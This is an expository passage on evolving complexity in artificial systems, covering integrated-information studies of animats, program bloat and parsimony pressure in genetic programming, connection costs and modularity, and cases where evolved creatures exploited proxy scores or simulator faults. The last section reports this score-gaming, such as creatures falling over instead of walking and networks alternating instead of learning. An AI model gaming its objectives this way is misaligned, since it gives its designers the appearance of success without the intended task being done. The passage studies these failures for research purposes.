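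### Must a good measure rise with fitness?

Edlund and colleagues used fitness to judge measures of complexity. They argued that a measure that does not increase as an organism learns to exploit its environment is unlikely to reflect complex information processing. They also suggested that the measures that did correlate with fitness reflect functional complexity, and that researchers could use them even when the organisms' fitness is unknown.

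This inference depends on the maze, because the researchers knew beforehand that the best strategy required memory. Animats could not exceed 70% of maximum fitness without using the signal in the doorway, so a measure of complex processing should have risen in this experiment. In Spiegelman's test-tube experiments, by contrast, RNA shrank as it became better at replicating, so a measure that rose with fitness would have been wrong, at least as a measure of structure. The test can reject a measure only where there are independent reasons to think that adaptation required more complexity.

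Edlund and colleagues conceded that their approach treats only useful characters as complex. They argued that this is not a problem for information-based measures, because information can always reduce uncertainty and is therefore always useful, and anything else should be called entropy. This defence works for information about the environment but works less well for Φ, which depends only on the states of the units and not on whether those states correspond to anything in the maze.

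The correlation between Φ and fitness is strong, at 0.937, and is not explained solely by the lineages' division into two fairly distinct groups, one with fitness above 70% and the other below about 60%. If Φ separated the two groups but ranked the members of each at random, the expected correlation would be at most 0.75. Φ therefore also tracked fitness within at least one of the groups.

But even a perfect correlation would not be a reason to select for Φ. Selecting for Φ itself would favor any network with a high value, and some of these are trivially simple. If the two units that swap values also each flip at random 1% of the time, so that the pair eventually passes through all its states, its Φ is about 1.84 bits by the formula above. Edlund and colleagues found that their evolved animats almost always had less than 2 bits. A near-optimal animat designed by hand in a later study had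 1.68 bits, less than the swapping pair, which is not connected to any sensor or motor.

### A minimum without a maximum

Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the maze experiment with 126 new populations over 60,000 generations. They found a rank correlation of 0.79 between Φ and fitness across populations, compared with 0.94 in the original experiment. Within each population, the correlation over time averaged 0.69 but varied widely, and in some populations Φ and fitness were only weakly related.

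When Joshi and colleagues plotted Φ, a measure of integration, against fitness for all the animats, they found a sharp lower boundary that rose with fitness. The only upper limit was set by the number of units. The hand-designed animat lay just above the lower boundary. Two simpler measures, predictive information and the information shared between sensors and motors, showed the same pattern. The group concluded that each level of fitness requires a minimum of complexity, and that organisms can exceed it without being any fitter.

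This explains why the correlation varied. It is high when most animats lie close to the boundary and falls as more drift away. Nothing in the simulation kept them near the boundary, because extra processing carried no penalty. Real nervous systems use energy, and Joshi and colleagues noted that they had left energy use out.

The boundary also explains why selecting for complexity fails better than a correlation coefficient does. If fitness requires complexity, a very low Φ is good evidence that an animat navigates badly, but a high Φ is weak evidence that it navigates well, since useless integration can raise Φ as easily as useful integration. Selection for Φ therefore increases a population's Φ but need not increase its fitness.

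Joshi and colleagues also switched selection off, by choosing parents at random, after evolving 64 populations normally for 45,000 generations. By then the best animats had reached 91% fitness and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. Within 1,000 generations without selection, the highest fitness had dropped to 0.03%, and the animat with that fitness had a Φ of 0.12 bits.

Random breeding therefore destroyed complexity in the maze but increased it in Polyworld. The two studies measured complexity differently, but their starting populations and mutations probably explain more of the difference in results. Polyworld's populations began with almost the simplest possible brains, so random changes mostly added complexity. The maze populations began the control with elaborate brains, and their genomes lost sites twice as often as they gained them.

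### Rewarding a measure together with a task

An experimenter can reward complexity and performance at the same time. In *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) multiplied each animat's task score by a measure of its brain. They tried eight measures, including atomic integrated information, connection density, connection sparseness and genome length.

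Schossau and colleagues gave animats two tasks. In one, animats had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Only about 10% of populations in earlier experiments had found a perfect solution, and the rest usually got stuck at around 80%. In the other task, animats had to produce random-looking sequences of numbers without a source of randomness. The researchers report that well-chosen measures sped up evolution and increased the share of populations that performed perfectly.

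They explain the effect through mutations that do not yet help. Suppose a mutation connects two parts of a brain in a way that would be useful after one more change. If fitness depends only on the task, the mutation is neutral and will probably disappear by chance. If fitness also includes the measure, the mutation can spread, and the second change then has many more opportunities to occur. Even genome length, a purely structural measure, can help, because a longer genome has room for more gates. A measure can therefore work without capturing functional complexity, as long as it favours the changes that functional complexity builds on often enough.

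A spinning agent would do badly under such a rule if spinning ruined its task score. But selection may still favor a higher value of the measure over better performance, unless the experimenter limits how much the measure can contribute. When the two scores are multiplied, an animat that gets 90% of the blocks right and has a Φ of 0.4 scores 0.36, while one that gets 60% right and has a Φ of 0.7 scores 0.42. Schossau and colleagues also judged success by task performance and used the brain measure as an aid to search. They did not claim that the brains with the highest values were the best.

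### More demanding environments

Another option is to keep the fitness function as a plain task score and make the task harder. Yaeger and colleagues expected that richer environments with more ways to survive would lead to more complex brains in Polyworld, but they did not test this. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested a version of this idea with falling blocks.

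Their animats had two sensors, two motors and at most four internal units. Blocks moved sideways as they fell, so the animat needed some memory in every task to work out their direction. The tasks differed in how much more memory it needed to tell the blocks apart. In Task 1, it could recognise a block of size 3 at once, because only such a block covered both sensors. In Task 4, it had to combine sensor readings from at least three time steps. For each task, the group evolved 50 populations for 60,000 generations and followed one lineage in each.

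| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final fitness | Average rank correlation of Φ with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 83% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 80% | 0.50 |

The correlations describe changes over time within a lineage, so they should be compared with the maze average of 0.69, not with Edlund and colleagues' 0.937. Albantakis and colleagues also used a newer version of Φ, based on what the units could cause in every possible state, not only in the states that occurred. Even with these differences, the Task 1 results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a good measure must rise with fitness. Thirteen lineages solved the task perfectly, and seven of them had a Φ of zero. One of the seven had earlier evolved an integrated brain, and its fitness rose when it lost that integration.

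In Task 4, animats evolved more integration than in Task 1 although they performed worse. All eight lineages with a fitness above 90% had integrated brains. Disabling one of the animat's sensors also made Task 1 harder, without any change to the blocks. Φ again evolved to higher values, comparable to those in Task 4, because an animat with one sensor must remember what it could otherwise have sensed at once. Disabling a motor had a similar effect. How demanding an environment is therefore depends partly on the animat's sensors and motors.

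Other animats can also make an environment demanding. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* reports experiments with groups in which Φ was highest in medium-sized groups. It was significantly lower in two set-ups where an animat's score did not depend on its interactions with others.

Integration was useful in these tasks because brains were small. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) explained that integrated brains can pack more mechanisms into the same number of units and connections. According to Albantakis and colleagues, a brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any task with enough units and time. The lower boundary in the maze experiment must then also depend on the 12-unit limit. Giving the animats more units in the hope of greater complexity might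 produce larger brains with less integration.

Among perfect solutions to Task 1, those with integrated brains showed 332 different patterns of behaviour, compared with 44 for those without. The task score did not measure this difference. Albantakis and colleagues suggested that this variety should help a population adapt when its environment changes, since some members may already be close to a solution. If so, complexity beyond the minimum could provide starting points for later adaptations, though none of these experiments selected for it for that reason.

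### Complexity matched to the environment

In the maze, selection set a lower limit on complexity but no upper limit. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) describes a mathematical model in which too much complexity is a disadvantage even though it carries no direct penalty.

Each organism in the model is a function that turns a cue from the environment, such as temperature, into a trait, such as the thickness of a membrane. An ideal function gives the best trait for each cue. The closer an organism's trait is to the best one, the fitter it is, apart from some random noise. Rappeport and Nitzan define an organism's complexity as the number of adjustable parameters in its function, and the environment's complexity as the number in the ideal function. Their main simulations used between one and nine parameters and began with 2,000 organisms of each complexity. There were no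 mutations, and each generation an organism's share of the population grew in proportion to its fitness.

In almost every generation, the fittest individual was one of the most complex. Yet the organisms that eventually took over typically had the same complexity as the environment, so if the ideal function had five parameters, they had five too.

The two results fit together because the fittest complex organism was a different one in each generation. With many parameters and many individuals, some organism will happen to match the current cue and the current noise very closely, but it is likely to do badly on the next cue. Statisticians call this overfitting, and Rappeport and Nitzan call the evolutionary version overfitness. They express it by writing the growth of a whole class of equally complex organisms as

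class growth = fitness of its best member × (that member's share of the class before selection ÷ its share afterwards).

In learning theory, the ratio in brackets is called the Occam factor. Suppose the best member of a complex class has a fitness of 0.9 and its share of the class rises from 1% to 2%. The class grows by a factor of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In a simpler class, the best member has a fitness of only 0.8, but its share rises from 50% to 52%, so the class grows by a factor of 0.8 × 50/52, or about 0.77. (Growth here is relative to other classes, so a factor below 1 does not mean extinction.) The formula is another way of writing the average fitness of the class, but it shows that a complex class is held back because its current best member is usually an organism that did poorly before and is therefore rare.

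Extra complexity was harmful in the model but not in the maze, probably because an animat can have surplus units that do not affect its movements, while every parameter in the model affects the trait. In the best lineage that Edlund and colleagues studied, three of the four internal units had no effect on fitness. In the model, a function with nine parameters can imitate one with five only if the other four happen to be close to zero.

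In Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, simple organisms always had an advantage at the start. Until selection has sorted the members of a class, the class's success depends on their average fitness, and simple functions are less often badly wrong. When Rappeport and Nitzan replaced the ideal function with a new one, the advantage returned for a while. When they kept replacing it quickly enough, the advantage never ended, and the winning organisms were simpler than the environment. Edlund and colleagues changed the maze every 100 generations, but this would not have the same effect because the new mazes followed the same rules. Repeatedly changing the rules to encourage complexity could reduce it.

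The number of parameters measures structure, and it coincides with functional complexity here only because every parameter is used. The complexity of small neural networks still rose with that of the environment, but no longer one for one. Larger populations matched the environment more reliably than smaller ones, because a small sample of complex functions may not contain a good one.

The model also starts with all its organisms already present, so it describes which existing levels of complexity selection will keep, but not how a population would reach a level that none of its members has. Rappeport and Nitzan chose a number for the environment's complexity and left out interactions between organisms, such as those between hosts and parasites in Tierra, although they noted that biologists often credit the resulting arms races with increasing complexity.

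## Program size in genetic programming

Animats in the maze could carry surplus brain structure because nothing in the simulation penalised it. Surplus structure tends to accumulate in genetic programming, which evolves computer programs to solve practical problems. From the early 1990s, researchers noticed a kind of growth they call bloat. The average program would stay about the same size for some generations and then grow rapidly, usually without a matching improvement in its score.

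In the most common form of genetic programming, a program is a tree. The formula *x* × *x* + 3 is a tree of five nodes, with a plus sign at the top, a multiplication sign and a 3 below it, and two *x*'s below the multiplication sign. A typical task is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Formulas with smaller errors score higher. New programs come mainly from subtree crossover, which replaces a random branch of one parent program with a copy of a random branch from another.

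*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) uses Riccardo Poli and colleagues' definition of bloat, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". This definition doesn't count all growth as bloat, because runs usually start from small random programs that may have to grow before they can solve the problem. The formula *x* × *x* + 3 + 0 × (…) gives the same answers whatever the brackets contain, so their contents can grow to thousands of nodes, raising structural but not functional complexity.

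Long programs take more time to run and are harder to understand, and they may also do worse on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much worse. The bound includes the logarithm of the number of tree structures that the size limit allows, so a looser size limit gives a weaker guarantee. Extra nodes can hurt predictions on new data when they fit noise in the measurements, but a formula padded with idle nodes predicts exactly as well as the short formula inside it.

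### Four explanations of bloat

One explanation is that idle code protects working code from crossover. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites several studies in which crossover and mutation made offspring worse more often than better, and a large share of crossovers had no effect on fitness. If a program has ten working nodes, a random cut hits an idle node half the time when there are ten idle nodes and 90% of the time when there are 90. The longer program has the same score but leaves more undamaged offspring.

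Longer programs in Tierra suffered more copying errors. But in genetic programming, a child usually undergoes one crossover regardless of its parents' length, so idle code makes that crossover less likely to disrupt working code.

A second explanation is based on how the number of possible programs grows with size. With a choice of three inputs at every leaf, there are about 3 billion trees with ten NAND operations and about 31 billion with eleven. William Langdon and Poli found that, above a certain size, the share of trees that compute any particular function stays roughly constant. Each extra operation then multiplies the number of programs that compute that function by about 11. Because there are more long programs than short ones with the same score, a random change that preserves a program's score is more likely to lengthen it than to shorten it.

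The removal bias explanation is based on the position of idle code, which tends to be near the bottom of the tree, in small branches. Replacing an idle branch leaves the program's score unchanged. Since the removed branch is smaller than average and the inserted one is average in size, the child is usually bigger than its parent. Replacing a large branch is more likely to destroy something useful. As a result, among the children that keep their parents' scores, more have grown than shrunk.

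The crossover bias explanation doesn't depend on idle code. Two parents of 20 nodes might exchange a branch of 15 nodes for one of two, producing children of 7 and 33 nodes. Their average size is still 20, but if no program with fewer than ten nodes can do the task, selection removes the smaller child and keeps the larger one. Repeated crossover produces many tiny programs, including single nodes, so selection removes programs that are too small in every generation and the average size keeps rising.

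### Evidence for and against the explanations

Walter Tackett reported in 1994 that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection and that programs did not bloat without fitness-based selection. Bloat is therefore a driven trend, unlike the rise in neural complexity under random breeding in Polyworld. Tackett's result also rules out the simplest version of the search-space explanation, in which programs drift towards greater length only because most possible programs are long. Selection must contribute, for instance by removing the many harmful changes.

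Linear genetic programming is a useful test because its programs are lists of instructions rather than trees. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) reports that these programs kept growing even though the operators were equally likely to add and remove instructions. The position of idle code in a tree cannot explain this growth, so the paper bases its explanation on the search space. It measures how many edits separate a program from a target program, and proves that a new program drawn from those one instruction longer is expected to reduce this distance by more. It also predicts that average size may fall very early in a run before bloat begins.

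*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* summarises a model by Stephen Dignum and Poli that provides evidence for crossover bias. Dignum and Poli first worked out the program sizes that repeated crossover produces when all programs have equal fitness. The model predicts, without relying on idle code, that selection and crossover together cause bloat when programs need some minimum size to be reasonably fit. The bloat is worse if crossover has already spread out the sizes before selection begins.

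None of these results rules out protection, and several mechanisms may operate in the same run. In tree programs, idle branches can absorb cuts while crossover also keeps producing useless single nodes. The linear programs show that bloat can occur without trees, but the tree-based explanations may still be correct for trees.

### The expected change in average size

All the explanations have to agree with an equation for average program size. Suppose a population has *N* programs, and program *i* has size *s_i* and fitness *f_i*. Under fitness-proportional selection, a program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness, *f_i* ÷ (*N* × mean fitness). The expected size of a parent is the sum of all sizes weighted by these chances:

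expected parent size = mean of (*s* × *f*) ÷ mean fitness.

Subtracting the present mean size gives

expected change = [mean of (*s* × *f*) − mean size × mean fitness] ÷ mean fitness = Cov(*s*, *f*) ÷ mean fitness.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of size and fitness, which is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. Symmetric crossover, in which the order of the parents does not affect where the cuts fall, does not change the result, because on average one child gains as much code as another loses.

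In a population of four programs with sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness values 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean size is 25 and the mean fitness is 2. The products of size and fitness are 10, 40, 60 and 120, with a mean of 57.5, so the covariance is 57.5 − (25 × 2) = 7.5. Dividing the covariance by the mean fitness gives an expected increase in mean size of 3.75, from 25 to 28.75.

*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) connected the size equation to Price's theorem, geneticist George Price's general result about evolving populations. Earlier experiments in Langdon and Poli's *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem* had supported applying the theorem to genetic programming. In some runs, the covariance between fitness and the frequency of a program component in the first few generations predicted what happened later.

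The equation does not distinguish bloat from useful growth. In the example, larger programs score better, so some of the growth may be useful. During bloat, the best score hardly changes, but the covariance can stay positive because crossover keeps producing failures, which are disproportionately short programs.

### Penalising size

A widely used remedy, parsimony pressure, subtracts a multiple of size from fitness:

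penalised score = fitness − *c* × size.

Programs still bloat if *c* is too small, and the population converges on tiny programs that do nothing useful if it is too large. With *c* = 0.15, the four programs in the example score −0.5, −1, −2.5 and −3, so the program that is worst at the task ranks first and the best ranks last. A good value of *c* depends on the problem, the available operations and the run settings, and finding it usually takes trial and error.

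Poli and McPhee derived a value from the size equation. The covariance of size with the penalised score is Cov(*s*, *f*) − *c* × Var(*s*), where Var(*s*) is the variance of size. The expected change in mean size is therefore zero when

*c* = Cov(*s*, *f*) ÷ Var(*s*).

In the example, the sizes differ from their mean by −15, −5, 5 and 15, so the variance is 125 and *c* is 7.5 ÷ 125 = 0.06.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Penalised score | New chance of selection |
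|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 25% | 0.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 25% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.6 | 30% |

The expected mean size is still 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 25. But the program that is best at the task now ranks below one that is half its size.

The new ranking follows from the formula for *c*, which is also the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against size. On that line, a program of 20 nodes should have a fitness of 1.7 and one of 40 nodes a fitness of 2.9. The smaller program's fitness is 0.3 above the line, and the larger program's is only 0.1 above it. Covariant parsimony pressure thus rewards programs whose fitness is high for their size. If the best program needs all 40 nodes, it loses offspring because of its functional complexity.

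The system recalculates *c* in every generation because both the covariance and the variance change. Poli and McPhee report tight control of mean size in their experiments, including runs in which they let programs grow in some phases and forced them to shrink in others. The method therefore reliably controls program size, a structural measure, but the experimenter still has to decide what size a good program should have.

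### Size limits and size as a second objective

A common way of enforcing a hard limit on size favors large programs. If a child exceeds the limit, many systems discard it and put an unchanged copy of a parent into the next generation. Large parents are most likely to have oversized children, so they are copied unchanged most often, and the population fills with programs close to the limit. A limit on depth, the number of levels in a tree, leads to bushy trees, while a limit on the number of nodes leads to long thin ones. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero, or repeating the crossover until a child fits, avoids favoring large parents in this way.

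Another option is to consider size only when two programs have equal scores. In the example, this would rank the 40-node program first and put the 20-node program ahead of the 30-node one. The best program cannot lose to a worse one, but the rule has little effect when fitness is a finely graded error, because ties are then rare.

Multi-objective selection treats small size as a separate goal alongside fitness. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both size and fitness and better on at least one. The 20-node program dominates the 30-node program because it is smaller and equally fit. Neither dominates the 10-node program, which is the smallest, or the 40-node program, which is the fittest. The 10-node program therefore ranks equally with the 40-node program, even though it is the worst at the task.

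*Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2022) reports an experiment that used NSGA-II, a widely used selection method based on dominance, on a population of 500 programs. Small programs soon became the majority, and larger ones started to compete only later. Single-node programs, which consist of just one variable or constant, always made up over 30% of the population.

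Evolution finds the most accurate tiny formulas well before it finds accurate larger ones. NSGA-II gives high survival priority to programs with the best accuracy yet found for their size, including duplicates, so copies of a few tiny formulas accumulate. The paper notes that this would be harmless if small programs were good starting points for larger, more accurate ones, but it describes the outcome as a loss of evolvability.

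### Growth in code written by language models

In some recent systems, a language model writes the new programs, usually by revising existing ones. These systems have no random subtree crossover, so explanations that depend on where crossover cuts a program do not directly apply. The size equation also needs a second term for the average difference in length between a program and its revision, because a model may tend to add code. In *Code Evolution Graphs*, van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found that models wrote more complex code with repeated prompting on three classes of benchmark problem, and that the added complexity sometimes hurt performance.

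In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to evolve code for choosing parents in symbolic regression. They report that, without a length control, redundant code accumulated and progress could stall. They set a 30-line limit in the prompt and, since models do not always stay within such limits, also selected survivors by both performance and length.

Zhang and colleagues' selection rule penalises a program for every other program that is at least as good on both counts, and the penalty grows with the similarity of their code. The rule therefore penalises exact copies, which should prevent the build-up of duplicates that occurred under NSGA-II. However, they ran each version of their system only three times, so the evidence about the causes of stalled progress is limited.

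A larger survey found much less growth. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 iterations each. In the 59 runs on mathematical problems, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times its starting length and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. In the 62 runs on programming-contest problems, which began with long programs, the length barely changed.

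These figures do not rule out bloat, because Pelleriti and colleagues tracked only the best program found so far. A longer program normally replaced it only by scoring higher, so the measurement would miss programs elsewhere in the population that grew without improving. The runs were also short. They also found that about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same line of descent, so the number of lines added would overstate how much new material a run produced, even if the programs did not grow.

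### A cost on connections

Penalties on size can affect structure as well as keep programs short. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that penalizing connections in neural networks led the networks to evolve separate modules, which are clusters of units with many connections inside them and few to the outside. Selection for performance alone seldom produced such networks.

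Their main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on each side. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. The network had to decide whether both sides contained an object, and its performance was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. The task divides naturally into a left problem, a right problem and a final step that combines the two answers, but the score did not depend on whether a network divided it that way.

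Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials with selection for performance alone and 50 with an added penalty equal to the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Each trial evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. They used NSGA-II but counted the penalty in only 25% of selection comparisons, so that performance mattered more.

They measured modularity with *Q*, which is the share of connections that lie within modules minus the share expected in a random network. *Q* is calculated for the division into modules that gives the highest value. A division into two equal, unconnected halves scores 0.5, because all the connections lie within modules and only half would by chance.

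| Result for the best network in each trial | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of trials | 56% |
| Separate units that solve the left and right problems perfectly | 0% of trials | 39% |
| Median performance | 98% | 100% |

The networks evolved under a cost were structurally simpler, with fewer units and connections, and their internal organisation matched the structure of the task more closely. Clune and colleagues suggest that they also performed better because evolution had fewer connections to adjust and a mutation in one module did less damage to the rest.

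A high *Q* is not enough to show useful organisation. Clune and colleagues found that networks with lower connection costs tended to be more modular, including among randomly generated networks. They also found that adding a connection cost increased *Q* even on a task that required information from all eight pixels at once and had no separate left and right parts, though to a lower level than on the divisible task. The separate left and right modules, and especially the units that solved each half of the problem, are therefore better evidence of functional organisation than *Q*.

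To find out why selecting for performance alone did not produce modules, the group searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. Both modular and non-modular networks with perfect performance existed throughout that range, so selecting on the task score did little to favor either kind. Below a certain cost, however, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular. Cost worked as a proxy for modularity because the two were linked among networks that already did the task well.

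Several controls support this account. Using a random number as the second objective did not have the same effect, so adding an objective was not enough. The effect persisted when connections were counted instead of measured by length, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules. As with bloat, changing what mutation tended to produce had little effect unless selection also favoured it.

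The cost did not make Clune and colleagues' networks collapse in the way that symbolic regression collapsed into tiny programs under NSGA-II. Low selection pressure does not fully explain this, since the results held in unchanging environments even when the cost counted in every comparison. Clune and colleagues also analysed only the best performer in each trial, so useless low-cost networks elsewhere in the population would not have affected the results.

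Modular networks also adapted faster to a new task. The group took networks that performed perfectly on the original task, moved them to one where an object on either side was enough, and evolved each again 50 times. Networks evolved with a cost needed a median of three generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. When the tasks were swapped, the medians were 12 and 222.5. Both tasks used the same left and right problems, which favours networks that solve them separately, so the advantage might be smaller on an unrelated task. The cost also still applied after the switch, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the modules.

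Clune and colleagues obtained similar results with logic problems. They also cite another group that read a preprint of their paper and found that connection costs produced modules in evolved computer chip designs. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, including Clune and Mouret, 2015) extended the claim to networks with modules inside larger modules. This hierarchy did not evolve without a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical. Networks evolved with the cost were both modular and hierarchical, performed better overall and adapted faster to new environments. Hierarchy still improved adaptability when the team controlled for modularity.

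## Simulated creatures and software patches rewarded by simple scores

A penalty on size or connections helps only if the task score it is combined with rewards the right thing. Such a score is hard to design even for a task as simple as walking. Researchers who evolve the bodies and brains of simulated animals together have usually scored them with a short formula, such as average speed over ten seconds. Some of the highest-scoring animals did not do the task.

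### Sims's virtual creatures

Karl Sims, who worked on computer graphics at Thinking Machines Corporation, evolved the best-known of these creatures in 1994. He wanted complex moving figures for animation without designing each one by hand. Each creature's body was made of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its brain was a network that received joint angles, contacts and light and produced the forces that turned the joints.

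The genotype was a graph of connected nodes. Each node described a kind of block, including its size, its joint and its neural circuit, and each connection attached one block to another. If a node connected to itself, the creature grew a chain of similar segments, and if several connections led to the same node, it grew several copies of the same limb. Each copy had its own copy of the circuit, so, as Sims (1994) explained in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, the genotype did not have to specify similar parts separately. A short description could therefore produce a body with many parts.

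Sims typically used populations of 300 and kept the best fifth in each generation. The survivors had offspring in proportion to their scores. Some offspring were mutated copies, with altered sizes or extra nodes, and others combined the graphs of two parents. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations.

### Falling instead of walking

Sims rewarded land creatures for their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that his first populations evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Some added a somersault to get further.

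A tall creature could score well by falling over. When a thin upright pole of height *h* tips over about its foot, its centre of mass moves *h*/2 sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of *h*/20, so a pole 10 metres high scores 0.5 metres per second without a working joint. Height depends on a few numbers in the genotype, and almost any increase in them raises the score. Walking requires suitably shaped limbs, joints that bend the right way and a circuit that moves them in rhythm, and a creature with only one of these may score nothing. Sims's mutations also changed large values by larger amounts, so a body that was already tall could become much taller in one step.

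Sims fixed the problem without changing the formula. Before scoring began, he ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the height of the creature's centre of mass settled at a stable minimum. A tall creature would already have fallen by then, leaving it no stored energy to convert into speed. For swimming, he gave more weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start scored less than continued movement.

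With the fix in place, selection for speed produced crawlers, hoppers and creatures that moved like inchworms. It also produced a surprising number of simple creatures that shuffled along quite fast, some by wagging one appendage in the air to rock themselves forward. The score now measured locomotion better, but it still did not reward complexity. The elaborate creatures are the famous ones partly because Sims ran many separate evolutions and picked which results to present. Those results show that selection for speed can produce intricate bodies, but not how often it does.

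### Krcah's jumpers

Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, used a different simulator to build on Sims's work and tried to evolve jumping. As Lehman and colleagues recount, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. In some runs, though, the winner was a tall tower that never moved but scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

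Krcah then changed the formula to score the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored almost nothing. But some new creatures were extremely tall and had scores nearly ten times as high as before, and Krcah found out why only when he watched them move. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung into the air as the body turned over.

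Both formulas give a high score to a long body as well as to a good jump. A creature gets longer when a block changes size, whereas a jump needs several joints to push hard at the same moment. The second formula failed because it determined which block was lowest only at the start. Sims had rewarded jumpers for the height of their lowest part. If the program redetermines the lowest part at every moment, a somersaulting pole scores zero while any part of it touches the ground.

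Krcah's creatures also showed that counting body parts can mislead, because a part can add to a creature's structural complexity without helping it. Some of his swimmers had small parts, such as a fin on the back, that looked carefully placed but had no obvious use. Lehman and colleagues trace one such fin to a large block that a mutation had added early on. The block later got in the way of swimming, but Krcah's mutations could not delete parts, so selection shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did least harm.

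### Faults in the simulator

A real tower would fall much as Sims's did, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented this failure. Other failures occurred because the simulated physics was wrong.

When Sims evolved swimmers, his simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. This works for slow movements but creates energy from nothing in fast ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)², where ω is the rate of oscillation and *h* is the length of the step. If ω*h* is 0.01, the weight gains about 1% in energy over 100 steps. If it oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times the original over the same number of steps. Some of Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the spurious energy drove them through the water at impossible speeds.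 His jumpers benefited from an error in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when the corners of two of its parts touched in a certain way. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions outtakes of these "unexpected methods of cheating".

Sims's published system used a more accurate integration method, which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. Lehman and colleagues write that once Sims had removed the faults, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

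Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells of muscle-like and passive material. To save computing time, they had their simulator use longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, assuming that small bodies were more stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. In one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out with a strong force, and the robots used this free energy to vibrate across the floor.

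This fault selected directly against structural complexity, since losing cells lengthened the time step and made free energy easier to get. Someone looking only at the final bodies might have concluded that locomotion favours simplicity. Cheney's group raised the minimum body size, increased the damping of contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Their system also produced more elaborate robots, including one that crawled like an inchworm using opposing muscle groups and one that galloped on long limbs stiffened by bone-like material.

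One can tell a bad score from a faulty simulator by asking whether the behaviour would still score well under correct physics. Krcah's somersault would, so he had to change the score. Cheney's group could keep the same score because their robots' vibrating scored well only under the simulator's faulty physics.

### Networks that alternated instead of learning

Neither explanation fits an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen with Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, who had both worked on connection costs. They were studying why neural networks lose old knowledge when they learn something new. Their simulated agents encountered each of a series of objects several times, receiving a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. In every generation, the researchers randomly reassigned which objects were poisonous, so that each agent would have to learn this rather than inherit it.

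Lehman and colleagues describe networks that evolved to score highly with almost no connections or internal neurons, and that ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated in the experiment, so the networks could score well by doing the opposite of whatever their last reward indicated, regardless of which object was in front of them.

This strategy needs only a memory of the last outcome, whereas learning needs circuits that recognise each object, store what happened after eating it and retrieve that later. The shortcut may also have scored higher than learning. Suppose there are six kinds of object. A perfect learner has to guess the first time it meets each kind, so it makes three mistakes on average. An agent that alternates has to guess only at the first object, so it averages half a mistake. More generations of selection on that score would not have replaced alternation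 with learning.

The researchers solved the problem by putting the objects in random order. If food and poison are then equally common, alternation is right only about half the time. The score, the simulator and the networks did not need to change, because the fault was in the sequence of test cases. Ofria's first test environment in Avida had a similar fault, since its inputs never changed. In the food and poison task, the lack of complexity was a warning, because a network with hardly any connections should not have been able to do the task.

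### Program repairs that passed their tests

The GenProg system repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to their code. A user supplies tests that a correct program should pass, and variants that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. The intended trait is a working program, and the number of tests passed is the proxy.

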